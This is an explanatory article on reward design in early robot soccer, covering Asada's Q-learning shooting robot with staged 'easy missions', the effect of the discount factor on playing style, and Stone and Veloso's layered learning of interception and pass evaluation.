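# Reward design in early robot soccer, from Asada's shooting robot to RoboCup keepaway

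## Why goals alone were hard to learn from

Robot soccer is a field of artificial intelligence research in which wheeled robots or simulated players play soccer without human control. It developed in the early 1990s as a test problem for machines that must perceive, decide and act in real time. Some researchers wanted their players to learn from practice instead of following hand-written instructions. This required a reward, which is a number that a learner receives after acting and whose total over time it tries to maximize. A beginner hardly ever scores, so although goals seem an obvious thing to reward because they decide the match, a reward for goals alone stays at zero until the first goal, whatever the beginner tries. Between about 1994 and 2001, several groups in Japan and the United States tried to solve this problem, but some of the rewards they chose produced unwanted styles of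 play.

### The robots, the simulator and the competition

In its own history, RoboCup, which runs the best-known robot soccer competition, credits the idea of robot soccer to Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who raised it in a 1992 paper. In October of that year, a group of Japanese researchers met separately in Tokyo to discuss grand challenges for artificial intelligence and identified soccer as a candidate. In June 1993, Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, Hiroaki Kitano and others launched a contest called Robot J-League, after Japan's new professional league. Researchers abroad asked to join within a month, so the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup. Eight simulated teams played in a trial event in Osaka in November 1996. The first official games followed in Nagoya in 1997. *RoboCup-97* (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reports that ten teams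 of real robots and 29 simulated teams took part.

In *RoboCup*, the project's founding paper, Kitano, Asada and colleagues presented soccer as the successor to computer chess. Unlike a chess program, which takes turns with its opponent and sees the whole board, a soccer player has to act while everything around it moves, with incomplete information and no central controller deciding for the team. The founders' final target was a robot team that could beat Brazil's World Cup side, which they expected to take decades if not centuries. Because sensors and motors were unreliable, they thought it infeasible to program a robot for every situation it might meet, so learning looked promising to them. But hand-coded teams did better than AI-based ones in the 1996 simulation games, according to *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge 97*, a set of test tasks for real robots. A year later, practically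 every simulation team still relied on hand-coded strategy, Luke writes in *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*, an account of the University of Maryland's entry, which was an exception.

Asada's laboratory at Osaka University studied learning on a real robot, a small radio-controlled vehicle with two motors and one television camera, alone on a field with a ball and a goal. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996) sorted everything the camera could show into 319 states, based on the position and size of the ball and the goal in the image and the angle of the goal. Each motor could run forward, stop or run backward, which gave the robot nine actions. Recording how good each action is in each state therefore takes only 2,871 numbers.

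The other setting was the soccer server, the program that simulates matches in RoboCup's simulation league. Itsuki Noda of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory wrote it. *The RoboCup Soccer Server and CMUnited Clients* (Noda and Stone, 2001) explains its design and dates its release to 1995. The server moves the ball and players on a flat virtual field and enforces the rules. Each player is a separate program that connects over a network and sends simple commands to turn, dash, kick, or say something to the others. A full side has eleven of these programs, and they may communicate only through the server.

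Luke gives the details as they stood in 1997. The field measured 105 units by 68, with goals 14 units wide, and a player could kick the ball only from less than 1.8 units away. Most teams gave their players a 90-degree field of view. Beyond 20 units a player could not read another player's number, and beyond 40 it could not tell which team the other player was on. The server added random error to every reading, with larger errors at greater distances, and did not give players their positions on the field. Sensor reports came every 300 milliseconds, but a player could send a command every 100, so it often had to act several times on the same report. A full match lasted ten minutes in real time.

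*Team-Partitioned, Opaque-Transition Reinforcement Learning* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) counts 680 × 1,050 × 3,600 combinations of position and heading for a single player in this simulator, or about 2.6 billion. For all 22 players, the number of combinations has more than 200 digits, not counting the ball or any speeds. A table like the Osaka robot's could not hold that many entries, so anyone who wanted players to learn in the soccer server had to compress the description of the game drastically.

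### Reward, policy and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes it as a loop. The learner observes the current state of its surroundings, $s$, takes an action, $a$, then receives a reward, $r$, and observes the new state, $s'$. The main difference from learning by worked examples is that nobody tells the learner which action would have been best. The learner tries to find the policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, that brings in the most reward in the long run.

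"In the long run" needs a definition, because a robot that will score eventually should still prefer to score soon. The usual choice is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps from now. Asada and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8 and gave a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. At that setting a goal ten steps away is worth $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, to the robot now.

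Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method for finding a good policy without any prior model of how the world responds. It keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action: an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The numbers usually start at zero. After each action the learner corrects the one it has just tested:

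$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

The new evidence, in the large brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and every estimate is still zero. The robot has the ball in front of it, close to the goal, drives forward and scores. The attempt ends there, so there is no later value to add, and the estimate for driving forward in that state becomes $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$. On the next attempt the robot starts one state further back and drives forward into the state it has just learned about. It gets no reward for this, but the best estimate in the new state is 0.25, so the estimate for the earlier move becomes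 $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (0 + 0.8 \times 0.25) = 0.05$. With more attempts the two estimates approach 1 and 0.8, and states further back also get nonzero estimates, so value spreads backwards from the goal one state at a time. This is how Q-learning deals with what Kaelbling and colleagues call temporal credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a late result.

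Before the first goal, every reward and every estimate is zero, so each update computes $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0$ and changes nothing. A robot that has driven around for a week without scoring has the same table as one that has just been switched on. Q-learning provably finds the right values eventually if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers $\alpha$ slowly enough, but this can take a very long time. Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees reassuring but "useless in practical terms".

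### Genetic programming

Some soccer researchers instead evolved their players with genetic programming, which starts from a population of random computer programs and lets each of them play. A fitness function then scores each program, playing the role that reward has in reinforcement learning. The better programs go on to the next generation, some as copies and some in altered form. Each program has the shape of a tree, so two parents can exchange branches (crossover), or a new random branch can replace an old one (mutation). The building blocks that Luke lists could form, for instance, a small program that sends a player to a point between the ball and its own goal if an opponent is closer to the ball, and straight to the ball otherwise. The method judges each program as a whole, so it doesn't have to identify which action in a match was the good one, but it needs a lot of playing time.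 Luke's earlier experiments on much simpler cooperation problems had suggested that a reasonable solution could take around 100,000 evaluations. At five minutes each, one after another, those would take most of a year on the soccer server. Rare goals are a problem here too, because if no match in a generation produces a goal, a fitness function that counts only goals gives every program the same score and can't identify the better ones.

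### How long a first goal takes

A reward that comes only with a rare final event, such as a goal, is called a sparse reward. As a rough calculation, suppose that scoring takes $k$ correct choices in a row and that only one of the player's $m$ actions is right each time. A player that chooses at random then succeeds with probability $1/m^k$. With the Osaka robot's nine actions, a goal two choices away takes 81 attempts on average, a goal five choices away takes 59,049, and a goal ten choices away takes about 3.5 billion. The robot's camera and image-processing computers worked in steps of 33 milliseconds. Even if each choice took only one step, 3.5 billion attempts of ten choices each would take about 36 years.

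The first goal changes only the robot's estimate for the last move. Asada and colleagues calculated the learning time for the simplest case, a single chain of $k$ states leading to the goal, with $m$ possible actions in each state. In the worst case, the robot needs $m^k$ trials to score for the first time. Since it then knows the last move, it needs another $m^{k-1}$ trials to learn the move before that, and so on down to $m$. For nine actions and five states, the total is 66,429 trials.

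A real field is easier to learn on than this chain in some respects, since many paths lead to a goal and a robot that turns the wrong way can often turn back. But the calculation also leaves out noise and opponents, which make learning harder. The exact figures therefore mean little, though the way they grow with distance does seem to matter in practice. Asada and colleagues first placed the ball and the robot at arbitrary positions in a simulation with no opponent and only 319 states. The robot nearly always ran off the field without scoring, and the learning had still not settled after a week of computing.

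Learning from goals is even harder in a full match. Stone and Veloso regard goals as the true reward in the soccer server but describe them as "very sparse", and in their set-up each player got only about ten training examples from a ten-minute game. Several players may also contribute to a goal. If a defender wins the ball, a midfielder passes it and a forward scores, the reward has to be divided among players as well as over time, and a teammate who stood idle at the far end may receive a share. Luke describes the same difficulty in breeding individual players, since it is unclear which of them were responsible for a team's win or loss.

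### Ways around the problem

Because the number of attempts grows so quickly with $k$, the simplest remedy is to make $k$ small. The designer keeps the reward for goals the same but starts the learner with the ball near the goal, where even random driving sometimes scores. Once the learner has useful estimates for these easy positions, the designer introduces harder ones that can build on them. Asada's group used this method and called it learning from easy missions.

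Another approach is to divide soccer into skills, such as reaching a moving ball or judging whether a pass will get through, instead of learning the whole game from one signal. The designer trains each skill in a drill with its own measure of success. A player can attempt hundreds of interceptions in the time it would take to see one goal. Stone and Veloso's layered learning works this way, with each skill helping to train the next. The designer still has to choose the skills, and a pass that is good in a drill may be a poor choice in a match.

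Designers can also keep the full game and add intermediate rewards for things thought to lead to a goal, such as nearing the ball, touching it, keeping it or moving it upfield. These happen far more often than goals, so the learner gets feedback early in its training. But it may learn to collect the intermediate rewards in ways that do little or nothing to produce goals.

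## Asada's shooting robot: a reward only for goals, learned from easy positions first

The Osaka robot had to find a ball, push it across an empty field and put it into a goal. Asada and colleagues rewarded it only for scoring. They did not give it the size or position of the goal, the weight of the ball, the camera settings or a model of its own wheels, so it had to rely only on a camera image 36 degrees wide. They believed this was the first use of Q-learning on a real robot with real-time vision. The Robotics Society of Japan gave the work its best-paper award in 1996, as Asada and colleagues note in the society's online history. When the robot scored too rarely to learn, the group changed the positions it practised from but kept the same reward.

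### States and actions

The group divided the camera image coarsely. The ball could appear on the left, in the centre or on the right, and could look small, medium or large, giving nine combinations. The goal had the same nine for each of three orientations, face-on or turned to either side, giving 27. An early version used a single extra state whenever the ball was out of view. The simulated robot then moved at random when it lost the ball, because the state was the same whether the ball had disappeared to the left or to the right. The group therefore split this state by the side on which the ball had last appeared, and did the same for the goal. That gives 11 conditions for the ball and 29 for the goal, or 319 combinations. *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asada, Noda and colleagues, 1995), a Japanese account of the same robot, counts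 243 states with both objects in view, 18 with only the ball, 54 with only the goal and four with neither.

Coarse states keep the table small and absorb some errors in image processing, but the robot's individual movements are too small for them. Each motor command lasted 33 milliseconds, in which the robot covered less than four centimetres even at its top speed of 1.1 metres per second. The goal looks small from a large part of the floor, so driving forward there usually leaves the robot in the same state. If only one forward command in 20 takes the robot into the next state, where the goal looks medium-sized, and the discount factor is 0.8, the estimate for driving forward settles at about a sixth of the next state's value. A move that always worked would be worth four fifths of that value. Single updates also vary widely. Asada and colleagues called this mismatch the state-action deviation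 problem and held that it kept the learning from converging correctly.

Their solution was to have the robot repeat a command until the state changes. For example, the robot keeps driving forward until the goal looks medium-sized. The algorithm treats the whole drive as a single action and updates the table once, at the end, however many commands the drive took. As a result, discounting depends on the number of state changes, not on elapsed time. A long drive across the far half of the field reduces the discounted reward no more than a nudge that shifts the ball from the centre of the image to the left.

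### The distance reward that the group rejected

Asada and colleagues considered an intermediate reward based on the robot's distance from the goal state, the final state that the learner should reach, which here is a scored goal. They accepted that such a reward makes learning much faster, but rejected it because local maxima in the estimates seemed difficult to avoid. A local maximum is a state that looks better than all the states next to it but is not the one the designer has in mind. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate gets stuck there.

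It is easy to construct an example. Suppose that the robot receives 0.5 after every action that leaves both the ball and the goal looking large, and 1 for a goal, which ends the attempt. If it scores at once, it collects 1. If it stays near the goal with the ball in front of it and never shoots, it collects

$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.8^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.8} = 2.5$$

The best policy under this reward is therefore to avoid scoring. Even a smaller reward for being close to the goal can discourage useful moves. A robot between the ball and the goal has to drive away from the goal to get behind the ball, which reduces its reward.

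But neither paper reports a run with a distance reward, so no experiment backs the group's decision, and there are no figures for the faster learning or the local maxima. In 1995, Asada and colleagues had put the objection more strongly, saying that unless the designer assigns the rewards exactly, many maxima appear and the learning does not converge. They cited only the introduction to a 1993 book on robot learning, edited by Connell and Mahadevan. The concern was reasonable, and potential-based shaping, a later rule that rewards only changes in a score assigned to each situation, deals with a closely related problem. It is still unclear, though, whether a distance reward would have made this robot linger near the goal or just learn to shoot sooner.

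### Learning from easy missions

Asada and colleagues' first attempt, a week-long run from arbitrary positions, failed. They compared the robot in that run to a small child who tries to shoot without knowing where the goal is or how far away it is, and who finds out only when the ball goes in.

It is unclear how much of this failure came from the starting positions alone. In 1995 Asada and colleagues reported that the learning converged in about a day on the same type of workstation, with a goal every 350 to 400 steps on average. They did not mention easy missions or give the starting positions. In those runs the robot favoured actions with higher estimates, which may have helped, but neither paper reconciles the two results. The group already had the idea of easy missions by then. In its grant report for 1994, *1994 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1994), it said that the idea cut the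 learning time from exponential to linear in the size of the state space.

The 1996 version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. The designer picks a feature of the image that indicates roughly how close the robot is to scoring. For the main experiment this was the size of the goal, which grows from small to medium to large as the robot approaches.
2. The designer sorts the states into sets by this feature alone. $S_1$ contains every state in which the goal looks large, $S_2$ those in which it looks medium-sized and $S_3$ those in which it looks small, regardless of the goal's position and slant and of where the ball is.
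3. The robot makes many attempts from varied positions in $S_1$, choosing its actions at random and updating its table. An attempt ends when the robot scores or crosses the edge of the field.
4. Once the estimates for $S_1$ have nearly stopped changing, the attempts start from $S_2$, and later from $S_3$.

Random driving does not distort the value estimates, because each Q-learning update uses the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the robot takes.

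The test for moving on compares the current table with an older copy. For the set of states in use, $S_i$, the program adds up how far the best estimate in each state has moved since time $t - \Delta t$:

$$\Delta Q = \sum_{s \in S_i} \left| \max_a Q_t(s,a) - \max_a Q_{t-\Delta t}(s,a) \right|$$

In the soccer experiment $\Delta t$ was 3,000 steps. The robot moves on when $\Delta Q$ falls below the threshold

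$$\varepsilon = \alpha \, \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \sum_{s \in S_i} \max_a Q_t(s,a)$$

The threshold cannot be zero, because chance keeps disturbing the estimates even after the robot has learned all it can. Once the estimates have settled, a move into the next set towards the goal changes nothing, since the discounted value of the new state equals the existing estimate. A move that leaves the robot in the same set lowers the estimate by $\alpha(1-\gamma)Q$. A lucky move that skips a set raises it by $\alpha\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}Q$, which is slightly more. The group summed this largest disturbance over all the states in the set to get $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.25, which the group used in a smaller test, $\varepsilon$ is a sixteenth of the summed estimates, so the robot moves on when they have shifted by less than about 6% in total.

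In the simulation, the starting positions changed from ones where the goal looked large to the robot to ones where it looked medium-sized after about 1.5 million steps, and to ones where it looked small after about 4.7 million. A real robot would have needed about 14 hours of continuous driving to reach the first change and 43 to reach the second. $\Delta Q$ rose sharply just after each change, as the program began to update states in which the robot had little experience.

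The group also ran the simulation without ever moving on from $S_1$. The sum of the estimates ended only slightly below that of the full schedule and far above that of a robot that started anywhere. This is plausible because a robot that starts near the goal also wanders into states where the goal looks small, and from these it sometimes finds its way back to states with known values. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the easy starts rather than the later stages. A second ordering, by whether the ball was in the centre of the image or to one side, also beat unstaged learning. All these comparisons use the sum of the estimates, and the group did not report how often the robot scored under each schedule.

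### The saving in numbers

Asada and colleagues estimated the saving on the same simple chain of states for which they had calculated the learning time without staging. With four actions and five states, a robot that always starts at the far end needs up to this many trials:

$$1{,}024 + 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 = 1{,}364$$

With staging, the robot starts one state away from the goal and needs at most four trials to find the right action. The designer then moves it back one state, where it needs at most four more to find the action that leads to the state it has already learned to handle. Five stages therefore take at most $4 \times 5 = 20$ trials. In general, $m$ actions and $k$ states take at most $m \times k$ trials, so with the Osaka robot's nine actions, staging reduces the maximum for five states from 66,429 to 45.

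These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The designer must know the complete order of the states, and the group admitted that anyone who knew this would not need learning. Each action must always have the same result. A state must count as learned as soon as its estimate rises above zero, even if the estimate is not yet accurate. The large total for unstaged learning also requires that a wrong action erase all progress, as driving off the field does. If the robot instead stayed where it was and tried another action, it would reach the goal for the first time within 20 trials, even from the far end.

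The group gave a weaker estimate for when the designer knows only a rough order of the states. If learning without staging takes time proportional to $e^n$ for $n$ states, dividing them into $g$ ordered sets reduces this to about $g \times e^{n/g}$. With nine states in three sets, for example, this drops from about 8,100 to about 60. The time still grows exponentially with the number of states in each set.

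To check the estimate, the group simulated a robot on a square grid with the goal in one corner. The robot could move in four directions, and each move had a one in four chance of failing. The designer knew the full order of the states. Without staging, the number of steps grew exponentially with the distance to the goal, whether the robot started in the opposite corner or at random positions. With staging, it grew almost linearly, with a slight upward curve because the robot wasted some attempts driving backward. These results support the theory under its main assumption, that the order is known, even when moves sometimes fail. The soccer simulation is a better guide to what staging can do in practice, because it used three rough sets and its states were much messier.

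### The discount factor as a choice of playing style

The reward for a goal was always 1, but the discount factor also affected how the robot played. Asada and colleagues trained simulated robots with different discount factors and started them from the same position. The robot trained with a factor of 0.999 took many steps to reach a good position before shooting, while the one trained with 0.6 shot immediately.

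A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an immediate shot goes in half the time, and that two more actions would put the robot in a position from which nine shots in ten go in. The immediate shot is worth 0.5. The later shot is worth $0.9\gamma^2$, which depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of shooting now | Value of taking two more actions first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
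| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.32 | shoot now |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | wait |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.90 | wait |

If the better position is five actions away instead of two, waiting is worth only 0.29 to a robot with a discount factor of 0.8, so it also shoots at once. A robot with a discount factor of 0.999 still waits.

In the Japanese paper, Asada and colleagues also counted goals. Over about 3.5 million steps, the robot with a discount factor of 0.999 scored fewer goals than those with 0.8 or 0.6. They explained that at 0.999 a goal is worth nearly the same however long it takes, so the robot has little reason to hurry. The count favours quick shooters, because they fit more attempts into the same time, and it doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded. Asada and colleagues also warned that with too small a factor the robot may lose the path to the goal. At 0.6, a goal ten actions away is worth only 0.006,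 so the estimates for good and bad actions are nearly the same.

For the remaining experiments, the group used a discount factor of 0.8, roughly the average of the two extremes. This value determined how much accuracy the robot would give up for speed, so choosing it was a choice about how to play soccer, though designers often treat it as a technical setting.

### Results on the real robot and against hand-written programs

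Asada and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, on a field three metres square, and then copied it to the real robot, which did no learning itself. The real ball was red and the goal blue so that the image processor could pick them out. In almost 100 tests the robot scored about 60% of the time, roughly 20 percentage points less than in simulation. The main cause of the drop was that the ball's centre of gravity was off-centre, so it often rolled in unexpected directions.

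Errors in the camera image also contributed. The program identified the state completely correctly in only about 60% of cases, and in 15% radio noise made the result completely wrong. Still, a single bad frame did little harm if the next one was good. When the ball and the goal were both in the centre of the image, driving forward was right even if the program misjudged the distance, but when the ball was off to one side, the same mistake made the robot miss. After one miss it backed away and tried again, which nobody had programmed it to do.

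The group also compared the learned policy with conventional controllers. One steered the robot to line up the ball and the goal as it approached the ball. A more elaborate version added a second rule that aimed the robot straight at the ball when the ball appeared between the goalposts. These tests were probably run in simulation, since the learned policy's success rate in them is close to its rate in simulation and far above the real robot's.

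| Controller | Success rate | Average steps to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, one rule | 72.3% | 64.3 |
| Hand-built, two rules | 98.6% | 73.2 |
| Learned policy | 78.5% | 56.6 |

The learned policy was the fastest, but it missed more than one attempt in five, while the controller with two rules almost never missed. Asada and colleagues pointed out that the hand-built controllers relied on measurements the learning robot lacked, such as the camera's focal length and the distance between the wheels. They attributed the hand-built controllers' slower times to slight weaving as the robot kept lining itself up, which better settings might have removed.

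A student who had watched the simulated robot for a long time wrote a short list of if-then rules as another competitor to the learned policy. If the ball was out of view, the robot turned towards the side where it had disappeared. If the ball looked small or medium-sized, the robot drove forward. If the ball looked large, the robot drove forward when the goal was in the centre and otherwise reversed one of its wheels, depending on which side the goal was on or had last been on. These rules scored about as often as the learned policy and needed about 10% fewer steps. The group suspected that the learning robot had sometimes knocked the ball in while reversing. It would have received the same reward for such accidents as for any other goal, so it may have learned detours from them. These extra steps are the closest thing to an unwanted behaviour in the 1996 paper, and they slowed the robot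 without drawing it away from scoring.

The authors called the results encouraging because the learned policy came close to the others without human intervention. That description is generous, since people had chosen the image features, split the lost-ball state after watching the robot fail, redefined the actions and decided which positions were easy. They had described the problem instead of writing the rules of play, and it's not obvious that this saved any effort on a task this small.

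### What staging changes and what it costs

Staging does not alter what the robot should learn. The correct value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The starting position does not appear in this equation. It affects only how often the robot visits each state, and therefore how soon each estimate becomes accurate. If the designer gets the order of difficulty partly wrong, the robot learns more slowly but should still arrive at the same policy. A badly chosen intermediate reward, by contrast, changes $r$ itself, so a different policy may become the best one and more practice won't correct it.

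The argument depends on a state behaving the same way however the robot reached it, which was only roughly true in Osaka. A state such as "goal small, ball lost to the left" covers many real positions, and the starting points influence which of these the robot meets most often. Staging may therefore have shifted the estimates a little, but it could not have changed the reward, which was given only for goals.

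Asada and colleagues summed up the method as teaching the robot only "from where to start". They contrasted it with learning from demonstrations, which have to show correct routes to the goal, and with learning from a critic that judges the action taken in every state. They also contrasted it with dividing up the task, as Mahadevan and Connell had done with a robot that learned separately to find a box, push it and free itself. Layered learning later applied a similar division to soccer. The Osaka robot learned to turn until it found the ball, dribble it towards the goal and shoot in one learning process, from one reward.

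The method requires the designer to find a feature that roughly tracks closeness to success. The goal's size and position in the image gave an order of difficulty, but its slant did not, because the robot can score from any direction. If the designer can't divide the states along such a feature, the method does not apply. Somebody also has to put the ball and the robot in the chosen positions repeatedly, which takes no effort in a simulator but a lot on a real field. Finally, there must be positions from which an untrained robot sometimes scores by luck, which may be hard to arrange once a goalkeeper is in the way.

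Staging also could not make up for information missing from the states. When the ball or the goal left its view, the robot remembered only the side on which it had disappeared. The robot could not score when it stood between the ball and the goal, because it had to drive around the ball with one or the other out of view. The group considered dividing the task after all, or adding landmarks such as corner posts and field lines.

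### Later work with moving players

The group most wanted to replace the method's hand-designed states. *Behavior Acquisition in RoboCup Middle Size League Domain*, Takahashi and Asada's 2007 review of much of the laboratory's work, describes a 1996 method in which the robot itself divided its sensor readings into states as it gained experience. A real robot using this method learned to shoot in less than an hour.

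In 1998 and 1999, Eiji Uchibe, Asada and colleagues turned to rolling balls and other moving robots. A single camera image doesn't show where a ball is going, so their robot first recorded its own actions and what it saw, and used these records to build a statistical model of how each object would move next. The method chose how much past information each model needed by balancing the model's accuracy against its complexity. Reinforcement learning then used the resulting descriptions as its states. According to Takahashi and Asada, the robot learned its behaviours successfully in this setting.

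Staging also had to change, because a goal that looks large no longer means an easy shot if another robot is about to get in the way. Uchibe (1999), in *Cooperative Behavior Acquisition by Learning and Evolution in a Multi-Agent Environment*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Asada, used the speed of the other players as the measure of difficulty. The learner faced slow players first and faster ones later. It also started with a simple description of its surroundings, and the method added detail as needed, based on the others' speed and the learner's success rate. In another part of the thesis, the robots learned one at a time to keep learning stable, because when several learn together, each one's estimates go out of date as the others change their play.

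With other players on the field, a robot had several things to do at once, and researchers usually combined the rewards for these into one weighted sum. The designer then has to decide in advance how much each reward matters relative to the others. Uchibe kept the rewards separate, as the entries of a vector, and looked for compromises in which improving any entry would make another worse.

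## Stone and Veloso's layered learning: a separate training signal for each skill

Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University trained players one skill at a time, a method called layered learning, instead of combining the rewards for several tasks into one. For the lower skills, a program recorded at the end of each short attempt whether it had worked, and the player learned from these labelled attempts rather than from a reward that built up over time.

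### Shooting a moving ball

Layered learning grew out of Stone and Veloso's work on a single skill, before they turned to the soccer server. In *Towards Collaborative and Adversarial Learning* (1998), they trained a player to shoot a ball that a teammate had just passed across the front of the goal. The training took place in a simulator of wheeled robots, adapted from one at the University of British Columbia. The shooter drove along a fixed line at a fixed acceleration and could not stop once it had started, so it only had to decide when to start.

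A hand-written rule started the shooter when the ball came within 110 units of the point where its path would cross the shooter's. This always worked from one starting position, but when the position varied, the shooter scored only 60.8% of the time. To collect examples for learning, Stone and Veloso had the shooter start at random, with a 1 in 37 chance at each decision. The ball took about 25 decisions to come within 110 units, and $(36/37)^{25}$ is about 0.5, so the shooter was about equally likely to start before or after that moment.

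Each of the 2,990 trials yielded the ball's distance from the crossing point, the shooter's distance from it, the angle between the shooter's heading and its line, and a label of goal or miss. A small neural network learned to predict the label from the three measurements by adjusting its numerical weights to fit these examples. During a trial, the network's output rose as the ball approached and fell once the best moment had passed. The trained shooter therefore started when the output was at least 0.6 and had just begun to fall.

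Stone and Veloso then made the task harder one condition at a time:

| Ball and goal | Player | Shots scored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed and direction | Random start | 19.7% |
| Fixed speed and direction | Trained timing network | 96.5% |
| Varied speed | Same network | 49.1% |
| Varied speed | New timing network that also receives the ball's speed | 91.5% |
| Varied speed and direction | Same timing network, plus a second network for aiming | 95.4% |
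| Goal moved sideways by its own width | No further training | 84.1% or 74.9%, depending on the side |

Asada's robot had also gone from easy conditions to harder ones, but it kept updating a single table. Stone and Veloso kept the timing network fixed while they trained the aiming network to work with it, using 783 successful shots as examples. Training was easy because the drill left only one decision to learn. A shooter that started at random scored about once in five attempts, so it avoided the long stretch without goals that stopped Asada's robot from learning.

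### The four principles

Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Layered Learning*, turned this way of working into a general method with four principles:

1. The task is too complex for existing algorithms to learn directly, from raw inputs to final actions.
2. The designer supplies a division of the task into subtasks, which build up from simple skills to the full problem.
3. The players learn each subtask separately from data, with an algorithm that suits it.
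4. The result of learning in one layer feeds into the learning of the next.

They regarded the last principle as the defining one, since without it the method would amount to training several unrelated skills. To make it precise, they described each layer as

$$L_i = (F_i, O_i, T_i, M_i, h_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the set of input features, $O_i$ the set of possible outputs, $T_i$ the training examples, $M_i$ the learning algorithm and $h_i$ the finished skill. The skill $h_i$ must affect the next layer in at least one of three ways. It can help to produce the training examples $T_{i+1}$, as when players in a passing drill use an interception skill that they have already learned. It can supply some of the input features $F_{i+1}$, so that a player choosing a pass considers a prediction for each teammate instead of the positions of everyone on the field. It can also prune the outputs $O_{i+1}$,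 for example by removing passes that will probably fail.

Stone and Veloso's soccer players had three learned layers: intercepting the ball, judging whether a pass would arrive, and choosing among passes and shots. *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents* presents these layers as an answer to a learning challenge that RoboCup issued in 1997. The players learned interception and pass evaluation in drills before any match, and pass selection from a reward during games.

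### Intercepting the ball

*Layered Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Stone, 1998), a doctoral thesis supervised by Veloso, describes the drills in detail. Interception was hard because the early soccer server reported the ball's distance and angle every 250 milliseconds but not its velocity. A player that ran towards the ball's current position could arrive after the ball had gone past, while one that turned towards its future position could lose sight of the ball.

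In the drill, a defender stood four units in front of the goal, and a shooter between 20 and 30 units away kicked the ball at the goal with full power. The defender kept facing the ball until it was 14 units away, then turned by a random angle of up to 45 degrees to either side of the ball and ran forward. The defender often finished with its back to the ball and couldn't tell what had happened, so a separate program with a view of the whole field recorded a save, a goal or a miss and set up the next shot.

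These random turns failed 76% of the time. Stone discarded the failures and trained a neural network with four hidden units on the saves. The network took as input the ball's current distance and angle and its distance 250 milliseconds earlier, and output the angle to turn. In effect, it learned to repeat the turns that had worked in similar situations. Collecting 750 saves at the random defender's success rate would take about 3,100 shots, which is feasible in a simulator that resets itself.

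The defender stopped 63% of the shots on goal after training on 100 examples, 86% after 300, and 91% after 750. More examples brought no further gain. These percentages exclude shots that went wide. Counting all shots, the defender trained on 750 examples stopped 86%, compared with 53% for a defender that simply ran at the ball. The gap came from the random error that the server added to the ball's motion. Without this error, both defenders stopped every shot that came straight at them. When the shooter aimed four degrees to one side, however, the trained defender succeeded 99% of the time and the other 10%.

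The task may not have needed learning. Another student, Michael Bowling, wrote a formula that predicted where the ball would be half a second later by extending its last movement, and it stopped 86% of shots on goal. A simple table of turns for different ball angles, read off the trained network, stopped 91%. Stone judged that the formula and the network had taken about the same effort and worked about equally well, and he chose the network because it suited a study of machine learning. Once the server began to report velocity, the group replaced the learned skill with a hand-written one.

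### Judging whether a pass will arrive

For pass evaluation, a passer stood behind the ball, with three teammates and four opponents placed at random in front of it. The passer kicked the ball to a randomly chosen teammate. That receiver and all four opponents then tried to reach the ball using the interception skill learned in the lower layer, so that skill affected the training examples for pass evaluation. An attempt counted as a success if the receiver moved the ball on towards the opponents' goal, a failure if an opponent cleared it, and a miss if nobody reached it. Of 5,000 passes, 51% succeeded, 42% failed and 7% were misses.

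Stone described each situation with 174 features. Half recorded what the passer saw, and half recorded what the receiver saw and reported to the passer. They included distances and angles to other players and counts of how many stood close to the line of the pass. To select the useful features, he used a standard program that builds decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. The first test in this tree was whether any opponent nearer than the receiver stood within six degrees of the passing line. If so, the tree predicted failure. If not, and if no opponent stood within 13 degrees, it predicted success. It applied further tests to the remaining cases.

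The tree also gave a confidence for each prediction, so the passer could choose the teammate most likely to receive the pass. In 5,000 new trials, 65% of passes succeeded. When the tree predicted success with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, as it did in about a fifth of the trials, 79% succeeded. When the confidence was between 0.7 and 0.8, only 63% succeeded, so the confidence was more useful for ranking passes than as a probability. Even with no opponents on the field, only 86% of passes succeeded, because receivers sometimes failed to collect the ball.

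Always passing to the nearest teammate worked 64% of the time, so the tree was barely better at choosing a receiver when the passer had to pass. Its main advantage was identifying when a player should keep the ball or shoot instead.

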